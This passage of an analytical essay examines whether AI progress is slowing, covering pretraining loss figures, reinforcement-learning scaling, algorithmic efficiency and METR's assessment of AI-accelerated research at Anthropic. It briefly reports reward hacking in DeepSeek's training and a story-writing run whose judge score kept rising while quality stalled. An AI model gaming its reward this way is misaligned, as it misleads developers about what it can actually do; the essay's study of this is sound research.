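Outsiders have therefore had to argue from less direct evidence. On 10 November 2026, Constantin reported in *Stanford AI100 report* that Stanford University's long-running study of AI had found that scaling was hitting limits. Twelve days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's own measurements. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

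OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the results: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. Code is more predictable than prose, so these figures can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94. For METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

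These figures are strong evidence that pretraining hadn't stalled. They also support Amodei's statement in April that nothing was slowing down, at least if Anthropic's models were improving in the same way as OpenAI's. But they don't confirm the scaling laws. Raschka, who had long argued that pretraining wasn't levelling off, still wanted to see the losses plotted against compute, because OpenAI had plotted them against time.

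Steady growth in compute alone doesn't explain the sevenfold acceleration. If compute grows by the same factor each year, the Chinchilla formula predicts that loss will fall by less each year than the year before. OpenAI may have increased its compute much faster than before, or found better methods or better data. It may also have trained its models on more code, which would help them on a test made entirely of code without making them better at everything else.

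### Why a lower loss is not the same as greater ability

Loss is an average over every token, including the many that are easy to predict, so two equal falls in loss can mean very different things. Suppose a model's loss falls by 0.07, about the same as in the worked example. The model may have given the right token a 7% higher probability everywhere, which users would hardly notice. Or it may have changed at only one token in a hundred, where the probability it gave the right token rose from one in a thousand to near certainty. If a proof or a program depends on those tokens, the model can now do work it couldn't do before. The Chinchilla formula can't distinguish these cases because it predicts only the average loss.

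OpenAI's results show that a small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in capability. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in loss by only 0.08. OpenAI says that after a further fall of 0.15, to about 0.76, a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7, but he added, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

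Forecasting works better for abilities that people already know how to test. Marin's researchers also use smaller models and another fitted curve to predict scores on MMLU and on standard tests of programming and school mathematics. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that small models with the same loss were equally capable whether they were trained on repeated or paraphrased text. So within one family of models, loss can be a very good guide to ability. Prediction is harder across the full range of tasks. Besides the abilities that arrive abruptly, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes tasks on which larger models do worse, or do worse for a while before they improve.

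A developer can also spend heavily on pretraining and get a model that few people want. In the autumn of 2024, headlines declared scaling dead, and the release of OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 the following February seemed to confirm it. The AI news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. Judging by the later losses, the headlines were wrong about pretraining, but customers had reason to be disappointed by what GPT-4.5 could do for them.

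Loss is even harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token then carries less information and is easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token would be lower even if its models were no better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could manipulate the measure. They argue that someone could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and that it would have a terrible loss on ordinary text.

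*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149, respectively, on a general measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which doesn't affect pretraining loss.

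## What more compute buys in reinforcement learning and at answering time

OpenAI's o3 could outperform GPT-4o with about the same pretraining loss because developers can also improve a model's abilities by spending compute after pretraining, either on reinforcement learning or on letting the finished model use more compute for each question. Reinforcement learning is largely what enables a model to make good use of a long answer.

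### Learning from attempts

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a pretrained model and, without showing it any worked solutions, trained a version called R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. Each round of training went like this:

1. A program picks 32 questions.
2. The model makes 16 attempts at each, writing out its reasoning and then a final answer. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
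3. Simple rules score the attempts. In mathematics the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs a set of tests. The model also gets credit for separating its reasoning from its answer.
4. The program compares each score with the average for that question. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in better attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely.

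Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for a right attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one. These numbers set the direction and strength of the adjustment. Every token in an attempt gets the same number, so a wrong attempt with nine good steps and one bad step makes all ten less likely. The good steps become more likely overall only over many attempts. If all 16 attempts get the same score, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

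Over 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer as it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, although DeepSeek never trained it on examples of this. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in training, both answer length and the score jumped.

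R1-Zero also mixed English with Chinese and wrote poorly. DeepSeek fixed much of this in the released model, R1, by adding example conversations and a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. DeepSeek did not use the reward model for reasoning tasks, and it used preference scores only in the last 400 rounds because longer training with them led to *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task better.

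### Thinking longer and trying again

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, so to do more calculation on a question it has to write more tokens. It can write them in one long chain of reasoning, storing intermediate results and going back over mistakes, or in several separate attempts. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the o1 model four months before R1, reported that accuracy on AIME rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent answering. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

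If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 100 independent attempts give it a 63% chance of solving it at least once. But something still has to pick the right attempt, and a vote won't choose an answer that turns up once in a hundred. Slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, report that voting raised the score of Google's Minerva model from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition problems, though the gains stopped before 100 attempts.

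Extra attempts help much more when answers can be checked reliably. A version of o1 that OpenAI trained further for programming scored 213 points under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allow 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

### An S-curve with a ceiling

OpenAI's charts showed that reinforcement learning had improved performance, but they didn't predict how well a larger run would do. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, aimed to make such predictions possible. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They compared training methods in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL, and tested each ingredient by removing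 it in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours.

The training problems came from a collection of 53,000 in mathematics. The researchers held back 1,000 of these and had the model attempt each one 16 times at regular intervals. They fitted this formula to the average success rate:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of compute, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling that the rate would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. (A and B are unrelated to the A and B in the pretraining formula.) On a logarithmic scale of compute, the curve is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

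For the largest run, B was 1.70. With that value, a model achieves 76% of its possible gain at twice C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid, so a further tenfold increase in compute can add at most the remaining 2%.

The formula, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the full run levelled off at about 0.65. A power law fitted to the same period gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. The formula's forecast was good, but it covered only a doubling of compute, while Marin's pretraining forecast covered a factor of 300.

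### What moves the ceiling

The success rate stopped at 65% partly because of how training works. As a model trains on a fixed set of problems, it comes to solve some of them every time, while still failing every attempt at others. It learns from differences in score between attempts at the same problem, so neither kind helps it improve. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling by leaving out problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. Adding new problems that the model can solve only occasionally would give it more to learn from.

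Better methods can raise the ceiling too. Calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe, though it made little difference once the other improvements were added. Amodei had seen similar numerical problems mistaken for a limit on scaling. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute.

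The effect of model size raises the question of whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes a model's occasional successes more reliable. If it only does the latter, pretraining would limit what it can achieve. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could check every move. They pretrained small models on human games, trained them on examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

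*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture in language models. After training on mathematics, one model solved 51% of the problems in the BoxNet reasoning task at least once in 1,024 attempts, up from 34%. On mathematics benchmarks, the models usually did better with one attempt but solved fewer problems when given 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning can therefore make very rare successes more common, but it can also narrow the range of problems a model can solve at all.

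### Ord's exchange rate

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's charts to compare the two uses of compute. In the o1 charts, a hundredfold increase in answering compute raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the second slope is half as steep, going from 20% to 80% by training would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart is consistent with this, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase that began with o1 and continued with o3.

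Ord also estimated how much more compute a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require. Each such jump had taken about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies put the equivalent increase in answering compute at about 1,000 times, which by his conversion rate means a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. He called this an educated guess, and it is the weakest of his numbers because it combines two rough conversions.

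Scaling up reinforcement learning had added little to total training compute until then because it started so small. In Ord's illustration, it adds 1% to the compute of pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3, so a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. But xAI had suggested that Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and a millionfold increase would take about five years of the world's electricity. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before the gains that needed little extra compute ran out. After that, developers would depend on longer answers, which they have to pay for every time someone uses the model.

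### Replies and new evidence

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra answering compute is often more cost-effective for tasks a model can already solve, and that reinforcement learning makes harder tasks solvable largely by making longer answers useful. But it argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI acknowledges that tests like this may overstate how well small, cheap models perform in real use.

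Cheaper answers make Ord's conclusion about cost less worrying, but they don't change how little a model gains from another tenfold increase in training compute. Epoch AI also objects that Ord read his slopes from a few points on OpenAI's charts, and that better methods can make the slope steeper. ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as the method behind R1-Zero, though at far smaller scales than o1 and o3. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100, the same as for answering compute. Nobody outside the companies knows whether their methods have improved that much.

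Pretraining affects the slope too. Shen and colleagues found that their models gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning when they were pretrained on more data, both in chess and in a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. As the chess models grew, the most efficient share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28%. A developer who improves both stages together may therefore do better than Ord's fixed exchange rate implies. Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI later published losses showing that it hadn't.

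Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), published just before Amodei's lunch with the Financial Times, describes training a model to answer correctly while penalising long reasoning. The model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again to reach higher scores. So reinforcement learning can get more out of each token, but Meta's best results still came from longer answers.

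### Amodei's comparison with pretraining

Ord's argument is compatible with what Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast, that Anthropic was seeing "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training". Both men describe log-linear gains, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points, but Ord worries that this number is small.

Published results support Amodei over limited ranges. OpenAI's o1 and o3 charts show roughly straight lines for competition mathematics. Meta reports log-linear growth on its training tasks and smooth improvement on held-out tasks, though it measures compute only in training steps. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern before their models approached saturation.

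But the middle of an S-curve also looks straight. Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs and could hardly distinguish the fits. When they continued to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-curve predicted.

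Gains on any one test must eventually slow. The o1 and o3 results show a gain of about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so at that rate another tenfold increase would take a score of 88% past 100%. Pretraining has a limit as well, but researchers have followed its curve over a far wider range of compute. A laboratory can keep gains from reinforcement learning steady by moving to harder and more varied tasks as the old ones run out, which may be what Amodei sees across the "wide variety" of tasks he mentioned. Progress would then depend as much on the supply of good tasks as on compute.

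The laboratories know how many operations went into reinforcement learning, how many new tasks they added, and how much each contributed, but they publish almost none of this. Public data support Amodei's claim about the shape of the curve over the ranges tested, but they can't show that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves a model as much as the same increase in pretraining compute.

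### Work without a clear score

Early reasoning models improved unevenly. OpenAI reported that people comparing answers strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, code and data analysis, but not for some tasks involving ordinary writing.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones, as Amodei had reported. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter pretrained model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the kind of prompt and how they scored the answers. The table gives some of their results in per cent. MATH500 tests competition mathematics and HumanEval tests programming. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test open-ended requests, and their figures show how often an AI judge preferred the model's reply to a reference model's.

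| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, scored by a checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, scored by a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training carried over almost completely to programming. It also helped with conversation, though part of that gain may only reflect how badly a purely pretrained model follows requests. It improved AlpacaEval scores less than half as much as training on conversation did. Conversation training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did.

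Training on more checkable questions didn't close the gap. Yin and colleagues also tested a model trained on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, and it scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval. This is some evidence against Amodei's expectation that training on a broad range of tasks will make models generalise, although those questions covered a much narrower range of work than a leading laboratory can. Whether gains carry over to other tasks also depends on the starting model. When Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems, one model often improved at other tasks while the second got worse at them.

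In the failure scenario Amodei described on the Dwarkesh Podcast, models would master everything that can be checked and much of that would generalise, but "we don't fully get there". The small models in these studies behave much like that.

Developers can try to score open-ended work directly instead of relying on carry-over. Recognising a good story is often easier than writing one, so a model may be able to judge its own attempts. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy of a small model to compare pairs of stories written by the model in training. When the frozen copy judged by a fixed list of criteria, the training score kept rising, but the stories stopped improving within a few hundred steps.

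Training worked better when it started with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, with half the weight always on the newest. The model then kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The method also improved its answers to health questions. As with mathematics problems, changing the target let the model keep learning after a fixed target had stopped helping.

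Amodei gave a Mars mission and a novel as examples of work that can't be checked. Both would take months or years, whereas the studies judged single replies and short stories. A model that can pick the better of two short stories may be unable to pick which of two mission plans would get a crew home.

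## How much progress comes from better methods, and how much AI now helps find them

A developer can also improve its models without more compute, by finding methods that get more out of the compute it has. If a new method reaches the same level of ability with half the compute, *algorithmic efficiency* has doubled. Any improvement other than more compute counts as a method here, including better data, network designs or ways of doing reinforcement learning.

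*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could automate the economy, uses it to combine both kinds of progress in one number. Suppose a developer quadruples its compute in a year and its algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold. Its new model should match one trained with last year's methods on 24 times last year's compute. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for 56% of that increase and added compute for 44%. Compute alone, growing fourfold a year, would have taken 2.3 years to produce the same increase.

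### Anthropic's disclosure

Leading developers usually keep their training compute secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically guessed too high. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

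Kaplan was replying to Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's losses two weeks earlier and suggested that developers use them to set common limits. He tracked Claude models since 2023 by their pretraining loss on Anthropic's own code and by their score on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan therefore thought that loss alone was a poor basis for a limit. It doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, it can be manipulated, and capping it might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier.

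His charts end with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores clearly higher than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

The Sonnet scores show large gains after pretraining, but they don't show how much came from better methods and how much from extra compute spent on reinforcement learning. The 10²⁶ ceiling is better evidence for Kaplan's claim because it includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than a fifth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, must owe a good deal to better methods.

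But "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Mythos and Fable, the models that matter most to Amodei's claims, could both have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. An upper limit also isn't enough to calculate how fast efficiency rose, which would require knowing each model's compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, its experience may not be typical.

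### An estimate from public benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated from public data that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. They first needed a common scale for models that had never taken the same tests. They collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that each score rises along an S-curve as the model's ability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. They then calculated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the scores at once.

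The next step was to separate the effect of compute from that of methods. Meta trained the different sizes within each generation of its Llama models with the same recipe, so differences in ability within a generation should come from compute. On average, ability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Among frontier models, the ability expected from a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and raising e to that power gives 5.9, so a year's gain at fixed compute was equivalent to using roughly six times as much compute.

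The 0.168 figure is the weak point because it comes from three generations of one company's models, with four models in each. Using only Llama 2 gives a gain of 4 times a year, while using only Llama 3.1 gives about 20 times. The full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it.

Two other problems affect the estimate by amounts that are harder to judge. Reasoning models score well partly because they write long answers, and the training total leaves out the compute for those answers, so the estimate counts some of the gain from extra compute as improved efficiency. Outsiders may also have overestimated training compute by a growing margin for newer models, in which case efficiency rose faster than estimated. (A constant overestimate would cancel out.) Kaplan's disclosure makes a growing overestimate more plausible.

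*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other estimates, including threefold a year for pretraining alone, and 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process of building a model. So sixfold is a reasonable central figure, but it shouldn't be treated as exact.

### Why the gains depend on scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated the total gain in pretraining efficiency from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000 times. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible.

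Researchers replaced one improvement at a time in a small modern transformer with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold saving because their effects partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested improvements, the total at small scale stayed under 100-fold.

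They found the missing gains when they trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading kind of recurrent network before transformers, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes larger models. They then extended the two curves to about 10²² operations, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, where the projected gain from the transformer was 352 times. Following the Chinchilla advice on balancing model size and data multiplied that gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360 times. The transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing made up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

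This complicates effective compute, which multiplies compute by efficiency as if the two were independent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer that adopted this design at the smaller scale and then only bought more compute would seem to have made its methods 3.6 times better by the time it reached the larger one. In the fourfold-times-sixfold example, some of the sixfold gain could likewise come from an old method becoming more efficient at a larger scale, in which case the 56% credited to methods would be too high.

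Estimates of efficiency growth also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models would grow 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all against ordinary transformers.

Their own estimate extrapolates far beyond their experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. A modest error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change the 352 figure a lot, though the two big inventions still accounted for most of the gains when they varied the difference in slopes by 25% either way. They ran no experiments on data, which Patel and Han found to matter more than design in small models, and their analysis ends in 2023, before reasoning models. The study is good evidence that the effects of scale and method are entangled, but it doesn't show how much of Anthropic's progress in 2026 came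 from each.

### What is left of the big blob

Amodei's claim that clever techniques matter very little is hard to defend for recent years. If compute grows threefold to fivefold a year and efficiency grows sixfold, methods account for 53% to 62% of the growth in effective compute. Amodei's chief scientist also says methods dominate. None of this evidence weakens Amodei's claim that models improve when a developer adds compute and the other ingredients on his list.

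Compute still matters to that progress because the best methods help mostly at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the inventions that made training 3,360 times more efficient for a large developer in 2023 made it perhaps 20 times more efficient for someone training with 10¹⁶ operations. A small laboratory might test such an idea, see little benefit and discard it.

Finding better methods also takes many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. If Anthropic divides its compute similarly, the total research and development compute behind a model trained with under 10²⁶ operations could be up to ten times what its final training run used. So the hypothesis still describes what a laboratory needs to make progress, but it doesn't explain well why this year's model is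 better than last year's.

That weakens the case for an endless rainbow, though it doesn't affect Amodei's report that nothing was slowing down. If Anthropic improved its models quickly with fairly small training runs, its progress is weak evidence of what a run a hundred times larger would bring. Researchers can fit a curve to the returns from compute and publish a forecast in advance, as Marin did. They have no comparable curve for inventions. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, a single invention, the transformer, supplied 72% of the gains over eleven years.

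### The feedback loop

Better methods could still keep arriving if AI helps find them. A more capable model writes and debugs experiments faster, more experiments turn up better methods, and those methods produce a more capable model. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that one generation of AI might build the next on its own in one to two years. In mid-2026 he estimated that AI raised productivity by 20–30%, which is useful but far from AI building its successor on its own.

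A large speed-up in one task can produce only a modest speed-up overall. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that half eight times as fast. The whole job then takes 56% as long, so they work about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding became instant, they would work only twice as fast, unless AI also took over deciding what to try and interpreting the results.

Cunningham and colleagues worked out when the loop would sustain itself, so that progress kept accelerating even with no additional researchers or compute. It depends on three quantities multiplied together:

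- how much efficiency improves for each 1% of extra research effort
- how much effective research effort rises when models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when efficiency improves

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster. If it is below 1, AI still speeds research up, but the effect fades unless the company keeps adding people or compute. They calculated that a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make research at least 15% more productive to sustain this acceleration. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared was 9%, though they stressed that this figure was uncertain and had been rising.

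### What METR found at Anthropic

Early evidence on AI's contribution came largely from staff surveys. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers automated research and found the report's survey nearly useless as evidence of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such questions unreliably.

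A small METR team then spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

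The figure comes from Anthropic's AECI scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that guess is right, AI contributed 80% of the extra 0.9. Without it, the scores would have risen about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI was making progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

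That is far more than Amodei's 20–30%. Both figures could be honest, because the models had improved since mid-year and a productivity gain isn't the same as faster growth in a benchmark index. But Anthropic's public estimates do seem to have been low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, the company conceded that it might have passed that point, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

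Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was able to disclose the redactions and which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

The 80% is the most doubtful of METR's numbers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it leaves out the compute used for experiments rather than for training the final model. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. If AI doubles effective labour, progress speeds up by 46%. The rate of progress doubles only if the company also doubles its research compute. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to add research compute, and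 Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this increase brings AI's share below half. The exact powers are debatable, but the objection fits the evidence that most research compute goes on experiments.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more awkward objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistance for that. Anthropic's models also began improving about twice as fast, but only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same one-off benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. This would explain why the acceleration looks so much smaller when other developers are included.

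METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration. A feedback loop should make the pace keep rising, rather than change once as it would with a one-off benefit. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. That points towards a loop, but the difference is well within METR's margin of error. Data from a few more models should make it clearer whether there is one.

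### What could damp the loop

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year, within the window Amodei gave in January.

Cunningham and colleagues list several possible obstacles. AI may stay weak at the parts of research that need judgement, such as choosing which problem is worth months of work. Experiments may run short of compute, since thousands of AI researchers working nonstop would compete for the same chips. Data could also run short.

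Some improvements also have low limits. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, further improvements can at most double that. AI is likely to be best at this kind of work because a computer can check the result at once, so the first gains may come quickly and then stop. A new network design is much harder to evaluate, and if its benefits appear only in very large models, even an excellent AI researcher would need an expensive training run to test it. Davidson agrees that this weakens the feedback loop, but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies compare new methods with those of a few months earlier, at nearly the same scale, so their figures wouldn't include much of the benefit from growth in compute.

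The loop could also run fast without making AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities AI research uses, such as optimising code against a score, from the broad ones most of the economy needs. METR's evidence comes mainly from tasks with clear answers, where reinforcement learning already works best. An AI that made each training run ten times cheaper might still improve slowly at work that nobody knows how to score.

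Developers could settle much of this by publishing more. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how research spending is split between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reports on how much of its research AI performs and how it allocates compute, with outside evaluators checking the figures.

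## Whether any measure shows AI progress slowing

A slowdown could mean a lower growth rate, a longer wait between equal gains, or a higher cost for each gain. The first two are the same only once someone has decided which gains count as equal, and that decision can determine whether a measure shows a slowdown.

For example, one test in the system card (a safety report) that Anthropic published with Mythos requires a model to speed up a program that trains a language model. On average, Claude Opus 4.5 made the program run 16.5 times faster, Opus 4.6 made it 34 times faster, and Mythos made it 51.9 times faster. Anthropic announced all three models within about five months. Progress was steady if measured by the difference between successive results (17.5, then 17.9), but it slowed if measured by the ratio between them (2.1, then 1.5).

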